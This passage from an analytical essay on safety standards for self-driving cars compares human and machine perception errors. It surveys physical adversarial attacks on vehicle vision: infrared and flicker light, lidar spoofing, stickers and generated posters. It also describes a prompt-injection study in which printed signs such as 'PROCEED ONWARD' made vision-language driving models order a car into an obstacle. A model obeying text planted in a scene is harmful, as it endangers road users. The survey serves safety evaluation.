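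Anyone who applies the test must also choose which human drivers to use for the right-hand side. Waymo's city record passes easily against average drivers. If careful drivers are used instead, the test becomes a careful-driver standard for harm, which is roughly the aim of current British law, but nobody has the figures to apply it. The left-hand side is also uncertain, because the probability of an attack depends on what attackers decide to do after the vehicle is on sale.

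### No unreasonable risk

An alternative is to require that a vehicle pose no unreasonable risk, a test that also appears in the UN regulation. The car industry has used this idea for years. ISO 26262, its main standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas. The definition includes no comparison with a human driver and no numerical limit, so the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle's risk is acceptable.

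The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company divides possible hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria for them, and assesses the evidence before it releases a new version of the system. It checks the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates. Waymo later uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked, but says explicitly that they are not meant to establish whether its vehicles are safe enough.

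For tape on a speed limit sign, such an argument might run as follows:

1. Road tests show how often the tape makes the camera system read 80.
2. The vehicle compares the reading with a stored map and keeps to the lower limit if they conflict.
3. Further tests show how often the map is missing or out of date.
4. In the cases that remain, the vehicle still adjusts its speed to pedestrians, parked cars and traffic.
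5. The manufacturer monitors the fleet for sudden changes in the limits it reads, and can send out a correction.

An assessor could accept this even though a careful driver would never have misread the sign. The careful driver might still be one of the acceptance criteria in the argument.

This flexibility is useful but makes the test hard to enforce. "Unreasonable" has no fixed meaning, and the manufacturer chooses which hazards to examine and usually holds most of the evidence. Waymo says it evaluates every new version this way. If so, the software that drove into closed lanes in May and the software that did it again in November had both passed the company's own checks. Under a careful-driver standard, an outside assessor could simply have asked whether a careful driver would have made the same mistake with the cones.

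### Harm that an average can hide

Koopman objects to judging vehicles by total harm mainly because a lower total can still include new harm to particular people. For this reason, he and Widen would also forbid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

Waymo's figures suggest that on city streets the average doesn't conceal extra injuries to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, though this is only a partial check. Its vehicles were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. For cyclists there were 9 crashes, compared with an expected 65, and for motorcyclists 8, compared with an expected 43.

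Waymo's crash comparison has no category for smaller groups such as children getting on and off school buses or road workers on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns robotaxis that put such children at risk by stopping for a school bus and then setting off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the known violations happened after the company said it had installed the update.

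Robotaxis may not endanger these children more than human drivers do. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many each group encountered. But Koopman considers a vehicle that repeatedly breaks a rule made to protect children to be driving negligently, whatever its injury rate.

A supporter of positive risk balance could respond by requiring a positive balance for every group. That would remove much of the disagreement in principle, but many groups would have too few crashes to show whether the balance is positive. Even over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles were involved in only 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The numbers for children near school buses would be far smaller. An assessor would have to observe how the vehicle behaves around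 buses, and would again be comparing it with a careful driver.

The objection doesn't fully support the human-equivalence standard either, because a limit on perceptual errors would be only one of several conditions that protect such groups.

### Facts that would move each side

The main argument that the bar is too high would fail if a manufacturer showed that its whole vehicle, with all its sensors and checks, rarely misread physically altered signs and read ordinary ones as well as before. If hardening still reduced accuracy on ordinary roads even in complete vehicles, supporters of the standard would have good reason to accept a larger ε.

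A reliable crash rate for careful drivers would matter to both arguments. If it showed that Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes than sober, attentive people, it would be hard to justify keeping them off the road because of altered signs that they rarely encounter. If it showed that careful drivers do much better than the robotaxis, supporters of the feasibility argument could still point to the gain over average drivers, but they could not claim that the robotaxis meet the level of safety Britain has chosen.

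People who would judge vehicles by total harm most need data on how often people attack vehicles and how often an attack leads to a crash. A few serious crashes caused by copies of one sticker would show that a low average rate of harm can rise quickly. Years of large-scale driving with many recorded attacks and hardly any injuries would suggest that the other safeguards work and that a separate rule about perception would add little. Regulators could start collecting this evidence now by requiring operators to report suspected tampering even when nobody crashes.

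## Are people and machines fooled by the same images?

The human-equivalence standard is more demanding when people and machines share fewer errors. If they misread different things, nearly every machine error breaches the standard, even if the machine makes no more errors than a person.

Some researchers have given people and neural networks the same ordinary or distorted pictures and counted the errors both made. Others have shown people images made to fool a network. Nearly all of these studies used pictures of animals and everyday objects, so the results apply only roughly to driving.

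### Counting shared errors

Two observers who are nearly always right will agree about nearly every image, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score that removes this chance agreement. They called it error consistency, and it measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what chance would give. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to compare raters:

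**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong about it. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For equally accurate observers, a score of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, and a score of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

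Suppose a person and a machine each read 1,000 images of road signs. Each misreads 50, and 15 of those images are the same.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 915 | 35 |
| **Person wrong** | 35 | 15 |

They agree on 915 + 15 = 930 images, so observed agreement is 0.93. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The error consistency is therefore:

**(0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.025 / 0.095 ≈ 0.26**

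The person and the machine shared 15 errors, far more than the two or three expected by chance. But the person correctly read the other 35 of the 50 images that the machine got wrong. If this person stands for the careful driver, the machine fails to meet the standard on those 35 images, even though it is as accurate as the person overall.

When both observers have the same error rate e, the expected share of images that breach the standard is e(1 − e)(1 − κ). For 1,000 images and an error rate of 5%, this gives:

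| Error consistency | Breaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 48 |
| 0.26 | 35 |
| 0.5 | about 24 |
| 0.75 | about 12 |
| 1 | 0 |

A regulator could not rely on a minimum score, because error consistency also falls when the machine is right and the person is wrong. Suppose a better machine misreads only 10 of the 1,000 images, all of them among the 50 that the person misreads. The machine never breaches the standard, but its error consistency is only about 0.32 because the person alone misread the other 40. To apply the standard, an assessor has to count the errors that only the machine makes.

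### Distorted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared the answers of 16 standard networks with those of ten people who had seen the same pictures for a fifth of a second each and chosen one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In one set, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, error consistency was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, did no better, at 0.066. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so the networks' errors had not become more like people's as accuracy improved over the years.

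The networks were much more consistent with one another. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S scored 0.711, and two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793 on line drawings. A sign that fools one manufacturer's vehicles might therefore fool a competitor's too. But these networks had all learned from the same photographs, and manufacturers who collect their own driving data may produce vehicles whose errors are less similar.

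Careful people also misread different images from one another, which is a problem for the standard. If two careful people each misread 5% of images and their error consistency is 0.331, each will misread about 32 images in 1,000 that the other reads correctly. A careful driver would therefore breach a standard based on another careful driver's answers. D, the driver's judgement, has to be something steadier than one person's answer, such as the most common answer in a group.

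A larger team that included Geirhos and Wichmann extended the comparison in 2021 to 52 models and 17 kinds of distortion. People were again more consistent with one another than with any of the models. Klein, Meyen and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) to find out how much of this could be due to chance. The gap between people and machines held up, but the ranking of the models was much less certain. Every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

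The score is very uncertain because a few images can change it a lot. According to Klein and colleagues, even with 400 images the confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, hard enough that observers get about 75% right, and no more than 90%.

This advice is hard to follow for road signs, because careful drivers nearly always read them correctly. In the worked example, where both observers are right 95% of the time, a 95% interval around 0.26 would run from roughly 0.14 to 0.39, even with 1,000 images. If one observer makes no errors, the score is 0 however the other performs. Testers would have to use unusually difficult signs to learn anything from error consistency, and a machine's errors on those might not resemble its errors on ordinary signs.

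Differences in accuracy also limit the score. On black silhouettes, the people in the 2020 study were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. At those accuracies, two observers can't score above about 0.56, even if the less accurate one errs on every image that the other gets wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores of 2020 at least partly to such differences. The early networks' errors may therefore have been more like people's than the low scores made them seem. This makes little difference to the standard, because an error that only the machine makes is a breach whether the machine sees differently from people or just less accurately.

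### Vision-language models

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used new kinds of distortion to test models trained on very large collections of web images. The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared several types of model on photographs with increasing amounts of distortion. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, made errors similar to people's under both mild and severe distortion. Older convolutional networks did so only when the distortion was mild. No model came close to being as consistent with people as people were with each other.

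In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi reported the first signs of parity on a narrower task in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that people had named in the earlier research. Error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.489. Four commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were more accurate than people and at least as consistent with them as people were with one another. The highest model scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. The most typical person, compared with the other nine, scored 0.616.

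The networks of 2020 already came closest to people on silhouettes. The test also used only 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and nobody had altered them to mislead a machine. Still, the result counts against the idea that machine vision must always fail differently from human vision.

More accurate models did not reliably make more humanlike errors. Of the 34 models that named silhouettes more accurately than people, 30 were less consistent with people in their errors than people were with one another. Some of these models may still come closer to meeting the human-equivalence standard than a less accurate model with a higher consistency score, because they make fewer errors. A regulator would need to know how many errors only the models made, which Athreya and Malladi did not count.

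### Quick looks at altered photographs

Adversarial images are a harder test of similarity because they are chosen to make a machine fail. Elsayed and colleagues tried to compare people and machines as evenly as possible. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people then had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed immediately by flashing patterns.

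Any disturbance might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so some photographs had the same alteration flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the attacked photographs than on untouched ones, and 22 did worse on them than on those with the flipped alteration. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and probably the same data. It reports error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked photographs than on those with the flipped alteration.

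In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues gave people only wrong answers to choose from. A person might see an aeroplane altered to make networks report a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attack's target label more than half the time, so the alteration had added something slightly dog-like to the photograph rather than merely spoiling it.

These effects largely depended on people having little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues found that the same alterations did not generally fool people who could look for as long as they liked. In an untimed test of cats and dogs with about 50 people, Veerabadran and colleagues measured error rates of 13.5% on attacked photographs and 8.9% on the upside-down versions. A driver at 50 km/h who can read a sign from 50 metres away has about 3.6 seconds before passing it, roughly 50 times as long as the brief exposures. A driver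 also watching a cyclist may only glance at the sign, but even then no flashing pattern replaces the sign.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for much weaker effects. In each of three further experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. The attack changed each colour value by no more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 32 in the brief-viewing experiment.

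In one of these experiments, the researchers altered one version of a photograph towards one category, such as "cat", and the other towards another, such as "truck". They asked people which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. If the alterations had no influence, people would choose the cat version half the time. With the smallest alteration, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

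The 52% result is reliable because so many people took part, but the effect is very small. It also comes from forcing people to choose between two nearly identical pictures, which drivers never have to do. When people had to say what a single photograph showed, they made few errors even with the largest change. The human-equivalence standard depends on how people judge single images, so these attacks leave D almost unchanged, and a machine that changes its label breaches the standard nearly every time.

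### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out which wrong label a machine had given an image. Five of their eight experiments used abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects with high confidence, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a random one. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

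Other groups of 200 people did harder versions of the task. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the network more often than they would have by guessing, and the share of images on which people did so.

| Task | People | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random label | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Choose the network's label from 48 | 88% | 79% |
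| Answer "What is this?" from the same 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Say which wrong digit the network saw in an altered handwritten digit | 89% | 73% |

Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the conclusion. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly by person and by image. Much of it seemed to come from people making educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which the short list of answers made easier. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. They could also easily make images that fooled networks and meant nothing to people.

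Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, their results do little to excuse a machine's errors. People guessed which wrong digit the network had chosen, but they were not allowed to pick the original digit, which they would normally have reported. Similarly, a driver may notice that tape makes a 3 look a little like an 8 and still be certain that the speed limit is 30. The standard depends on what the driver concludes, so a driver who understands why the machine misread the sign but still reads it correctly has not been fooled.

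### Attacks on hardened networks

The attacks that fool people most come from networks trained to resist attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested image alterations computed using several versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and the others hardened against attack to different degrees. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine groups of animals. The total change to each image stayed within a limit at which random noise does not normally affect people's answers.

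At that limit, alterations from one of the hardened networks changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Changing the viewing time between a tenth and four-fifths of a second made little difference, so the effect didn't depend on a very brief look.

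The likely reason is that hardening stops a network from relying on faint patterns that people ignore. An attacker then has to change features that people use too, such as an animal's outline or face. Hardening a network might therefore help a manufacturer both by reducing the errors it makes under attack and by making more of the remaining errors ones that a careful driver would also make.

The overlap is still far from complete. People needed about twice as much change as a second hardened network did to be misled equally often. Some images changed by an amount between those two levels fool the machine but not the person, and each of these is a breach. The experiment also allowed changes up to ten times as large as those the network had learned to resist, so the results are better evidence about large alterations than about small ones.

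Reznik and colleagues give a further reason for caution. They tested people and hardened classifiers on pictures that the classifiers disagreed about. Even on the pictures that all ten viewers agreed about, each classifier matched people only 45% to 55% of the time, so uncertainty among the viewers cannot explain the mismatch. The researchers also simulated a classifier that judged the pictures as people do, and it would have agreed with the viewers at least 85% of the time.

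The two experiments are compatible, because a network can use many of the same features as people and still place the boundary between two categories differently.

The same four classifiers did better on pictures designed to divide other classifiers, agreeing with people between 65% and 72% of the time. This is the most useful result for testers, because it means that a regulator who tested every vehicle with one standard set of attacked images would miss many of the weaknesses particular to each network. Testers would have to search for attacks on each vehicle's own software. Higher scores for attack resistance did not help identify the more humanlike classifiers, at least among the 17 others that Reznik and colleagues tested.

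Someone with a copy of a vehicle's software can search for images that fool it, but nobody can search a person's brain that way, so people may have hidden weaknesses too. In that respect, the comparison is unfair to machines. This matters less for a rule about what might happen on the road than for a scientific comparison of people and machines, because attackers can't search drivers' brains either.

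### When an attack changes what the picture shows

If an alteration is strong enough to convince people, the original label may no longer be right. *L-WISE* (2024) encountered this problem while using small alterations to make image categories easier for people to learn. Some of the alterations seemed to strengthen features already in the picture, while others seemed to add new ones.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this affects a standard test. They attacked 10,000 tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. Their best network still labelled 7,371 correctly. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label the other 2,629.

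The three people got about 64% of these right on average, which was 25% lower than on the untouched versions. They never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right. If they would have labelled all of those correctly, their estimated accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also projected that networks' accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power was used to train them. They concluded that part of the remaining error came from the test itself.

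They classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network gave the same wrong answer as most of the raters. One image, for example, had started as a horse but no longer looked like one to people. The rest of the invalid images were unclear.

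For the human-equivalence standard, the network's 727 errors on invalid images are not breaches, because people could not reliably give the original label either. That changes the network's error rate:

| | Images | Network's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacked images | 10,000 | 2,629 | 26.3% |
| Without the invalid images | 9,273 | 1,902 | 20.5% |

Scores for attack resistance therefore make networks look somewhat further from the human standard than they are. The correction removes only a minority of the errors. It also relies on the judgments of three raters, all of whom worked on the project, and on photographs so small that people struggle with some of them even before an attack. Larger photographs might produce more or fewer invalid images.

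People may also disagree about what the unclear images show. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes nearly 20,000 generated images of digits that were ambiguous to networks or classified differently by different networks, and analyses 116,715 answers from 246 people. If half of careful drivers would read an image as 30 and half as 80, the most common answer is almost arbitrary, so a regulator would have to decide how many drivers must be fooled before a machine's error is excusable.

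### When the machine misses a real change

A machine can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown this with handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same problem even in networks mathematically guaranteed to keep their answer under any alteration below a certain size. They made alterations below that size that changed what people saw, so the guarantee forced the network to keep a label that was now wrong.

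A guarantee can be too wide. Suppose that a genuine 30 sign and a genuine 80 sign differ in only 3% of their area, where the 3 closes up into an 8. A manufacturer can't guarantee that changing up to 2% of either sign never alters the reading, because an image halfway between the two differs from each by 1.5%, and the software would have to read it as both 30 and 80. If the manufacturer gives a 3% guarantee for the 30 sign alone, the software must read every genuine 80 sign as 30.

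Tramèr and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. Standard datasets contain clues that predict the right label and remain even after large alterations to the image. A network that relies on such a clue can do well on the dataset and on tests of resistance to alteration, while ignoring the details that people use to tell two things apart.

Large vision-language models may also miss changes because they rely on what they remember. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested 15 of them on classic visual illusions, altered so that the familiar answer was no longer right. Many models kept giving the familiar answer well after the change had become large enough for people to notice. GPT-5 came second of the 15 on similar pictures without an illusion, but last on the altered illusions. The researchers concluded that the more capable models tended to rely more on memory. A driver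 on a familiar street can make the same mistake when the speed limit changes, though a careful driver is supposed to look for such changes.

The no-change version of the standard doesn't catch these errors, such as when a machine still reports 30 after a highway authority has repainted the sign as 20. Requiring the machine's answer to change whenever the driver's does would catch them, but it would also penalise a machine for being better than a person. For example, a machine would fail if it still correctly read 30 after a vandal's thin paint made drivers read 80.

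A better repair is to bring in the truth. Let T(x′) be what the altered scene really contains, such as the legal speed limit or a pedestrian on the crossing. The condition then becomes:

**If D(x′) = T(x′), then M(x′) = T(x′).**

The machine must judge a scene correctly whenever a careful driver would. The driver correctly reads the repainted sign as 20, so a machine that still reports 30 violates this condition. The driver misreads the sign with the vandal's thin paint, so the condition does not apply there, and a machine that reads 30 does not violate it.

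This version requires testers to know the truth without relying on what people see. That is hard with an altered photograph, because people's answers may be the only evidence of what it now shows. It is much easier on a test track, where the testers choose the speed limit and place the pedestrian dummy themselves.

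## Attacks a driver cannot see, and attacks a driver would ignore

Researchers have attacked vehicle vision in the physical world with lasers, lamps, stickers, posters and written signs. A careful driver could not detect some of these attacks. Others are in plain view, but the driver would ignore them or still read the road correctly. A few would mislead the driver too, and under the human-equivalence standard the vehicle's error is excusable only in those cases.

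### Infrared light and flicker

Camera sensors detect some infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some vehicle manufacturers leave the filter out so that the camera works better at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at stop signs and speed limit signs. The signs looked normal to people nearby, but an unfiltered camera recorded a coloured stain on part of the sign, and the sign-recognition network often classified it as a different sign. Indoors, with nothing moving, the attack worked up to 100% of the time. Outdoors, with the camera in a car moving at 5 to 13 km/h, the networks misclassified the sign in at least 80% of video frames.

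Whether the attack worked depended on the detector and the sign. One common detector misread the stop sign when the camera was 6 metres away, but not at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Every detector misread the speed limit sign at all four distances. Manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have an infrared filter, but Sato and colleagues believe the Tesla Model 3's cameras have none.

Later infrared attacks are more flexible. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates averaging over 90% at almost every camera position, and its tests included drives past the sign at up to 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a fast-spinning infrared display whose pattern the attacker can change or switch on at will. With it, an attacker could target a single vehicle and leave no evidence on the sign.

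*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack using visible light that flickers faster than the human eye can follow, a limit of roughly 50 to 90 flashes a second. Many vehicle cameras record an image line by line, so rapid flicker leaves coloured stripes across the picture. On a real road, at about 10 km/h, a network misread a stop sign lit this way in 81.5% of frames on average, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer it gave. A more elaborate version made the network report the attacker's chosen answer, "priority road", in 83.2% of frames on average and 97% in the best run, but the attacker first had to clip a sensor to the camera's power wire. The simpler version failed completely on a yield sign when the attacker did not know how the network worked inside.

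Both teams used automotive cameras but ran research networks on the images, not the software of a car on sale.

### False lidar returns

An attacker can deceive a lidar by sending it false laser pulses. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an early experiment in which a lidar detected two walls that did not exist. An attacker can also hide a real object from the lidar, which is more likely to cause a serious crash.

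*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of lidar spoofing at realistic speeds. Earlier researchers had attacked vehicles moving at 5 km/h at most. The new equipment could aim at a car from 110 metres away. As the car approached at 60 km/h, the attack removed an object from its lidar data at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers estimate that a car needs those 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, so the object would reappear too late.

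In a separate test, the vehicle, controlled by open-source driving software, failed to detect a mock car ahead and drove into it. Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road to avoid damage and injury.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates electromagnetic interference as another way to alter a lidar's output. People cannot sense either signal, but a driver would still see a car that the attack had removed from the lidar data.

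### Stickers, road patches and projections

The best-known visible attack dates from 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A driver would almost certainly take the stickers for vandalism and stop.

The stickers can be simple. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports positions at which one or two plain black or white stickers misled a network on every street sign tested. The researchers added the stickers digitally to Street View pictures, so the result still needs to be tested on real signs.

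*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the 2018 method to a real 35 mph sign, using two printed bars that covered about 19% of it. Four ordinary networks each classified photographs taken from four distances and got 6 of 16 right. Versions trained in a new way got 12 of 16 right. The improvement is encouraging, but the farthest photograph was taken from only 4.6 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The bars were also designed to fool other networks, so an attacker who targeted the improved ones directly might do better.

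Attackers can alter the road surface too. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) misled a commercial lane-keeping system with patches that resemble dirt. Its 80 scenarios came from recordings of real driving. In simulation, the attack caused a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. A careful driver would steer straight over a patch of dirt, so the system clearly fails the human-equivalence standard.

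The standard is harder to apply to projected images, because a driver may not be looking when one appears. The 2021 survey describes an experiment in which a projector made a vehicle treat false signs as real. Suppose someone projects a stop sign onto a wall for a fifth of a second. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records it six times, while a driver who is checking a mirror misses it. Although the driver avoided the deception only by luck, a vehicle that stops still breaches the standard. The manufacturer can easily fix this by making the vehicle ignore signs that vanish so quickly, since real signs stay in place.

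### Posters that a machine takes for signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a machine identifies as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In physical-world tests across different distances, angles, signs and lighting, the attack worked 83.3% of the time.

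Unusually for research on attacks, they also asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign. The table compares their answers with the average results of eight detectors on digital versions of false stop signs.

| Picture | People who saw a real sign | Detectors that reported a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | not reported |
| Older generated picture with the word "STOP" | 68% | 45.8% |
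| Older generated picture without the word | 26% | 15.3% |
| Older pattern, computed pixel by pixel | 21% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 82.7% |

If D, the driver's judgement, is the most common answer, DiffSign does not deceive the driver, and a machine that reports a stop sign breaches the standard. The older picture with the word "STOP" deceived most people, so the standard would excuse a machine that made the same mistake. Ma and colleagues do not count that picture as an attack, because they count a false sign only if people do not take it for a real one. Security researchers often define attacks this way, so their papers contain few of the cases that the human-equivalence standard would excuse. A high success rate in such a paper therefore can't show what share of all possible deceptions would breach the standard.

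A further experiment suggests why people and machines differed. Ma and colleagues made false stop signs that each lacked one feature of a real one. Without the text, people recognised 19% of the signs as stop signs and the machine recognised 82%. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. People relied mostly on the word, while the machine relied more on shape and colour.

### Written commands

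Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which can read text in a scene and may treat it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for sign wording and colours that would make such a model give a dangerous command. In one set of road scenes with pedestrians crossing, their signs changed the decision of a system running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about 82% of the time. A sign with the word "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme but worked in another.

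They then tried printed signs on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. The table shows how often each model output a command to go forward anyway.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot ahead | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly described the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but still gave the command to move forward because a sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". Because the model erred only in its decision, this would not breach a standard limited to perception, even though no careful driver would obey a sign telling her to drive into the vehicle in front.

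Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that English-speaking bystanders could read such a sign and report it, but versions in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a search for text that makes a model reason at unnecessary length, which slows the robot but may not change the model's answer.

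Careful drivers obey a road worker's handwritten "Lane closed" board but ignore a stranger's "Proceed" placard, because they judge who put up the text and whether following it would be safe. A manufacturer therefore could not solve the problem by making vehicles ignore all unofficial text, since they would also ignore the road worker's board.

### Forged signs and painted walls

An attacker can mislead both human drivers and automated vehicles by swapping two genuine signs or putting up a good copy of one. Neither method requires knowledge of neural networks.

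In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes videos, drove a Tesla Model Y at a styrofoam wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. The car was travelling at 40 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and went through the wall, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. A Lexus with a Luminar lidar stopped. The Tesla also hit a child-sized mannequin in simulated rain and fog, Victor Tangermann of Futurism reports. Both cars had passed the first test, according to InsideEVs.

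Some critics accused Rober of faking the video, citing inconsistencies in the footage, and others objected to how heavily it promoted Luminar, according to TechYes. The title asked whether viewers could fool a "self driving car", but neither car was self-driving. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) adds that Rober used an older version of Autopilot. These objections limit what the video shows about Tesla's newer software, but they matter less for the general point that a camera system can mistake a picture for a road.

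The test included no human drivers, which is its main gap as evidence for the human-equivalence standard. At 40 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 40 metres to stop, so she would have to become suspicious at least that far from the picture. She might well do so, because a flat picture has the right perspective from only one spot, and as the car approaches, the painted trees do not shift against each other as real trees would. The Tesla's error would breach the standard if most careful drivers would stop in time, but not if most would crash. Either way, the lidar car did better, which supports the argument that extra sensors should raise a manufacturer's duty.

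### Tests on cars that people can buy

A network in a laboratory may be easier to fool than a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial system, but that system may not be typical.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a wider range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but success rates overall were much lower than expected.

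One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign until the car has passed it. To hide a real sign, the attacker then has to succeed in every frame, because a single correct reading may be enough for the car to store the sign. To create a false sign, one success may be enough. If an attack works in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chances over n frames are:

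**Hiding a real sign: pⁿ**

**Creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a vehicle accepts a sign after detecting it in any one of 20 independent frames, an attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames succeeds 12% of the time, while one that creates a false sign in 10% of frames succeeds 88% of the time. Real systems probably need several matching frames, and neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true difference would be smaller, but attacks that create false signs would still succeed more often.

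DiffSign fits this pattern. Ma and colleagues tested their false signs on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. They drove each car past ten times in each arrangement, clearing the system's memory between runs. A 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display 97% of the time.

The low rate in the earlier study therefore does not guarantee safety. The high rate for DiffSign does not show that cars would brake, because Ma and colleagues recorded what appeared on the display, not how the car drove. Both studies tested sign recognition in ordinary cars, whereas a robotaxi with a stored map might reject a 5 km/h limit on a fast road.

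### Whether people notice, and whether it matters

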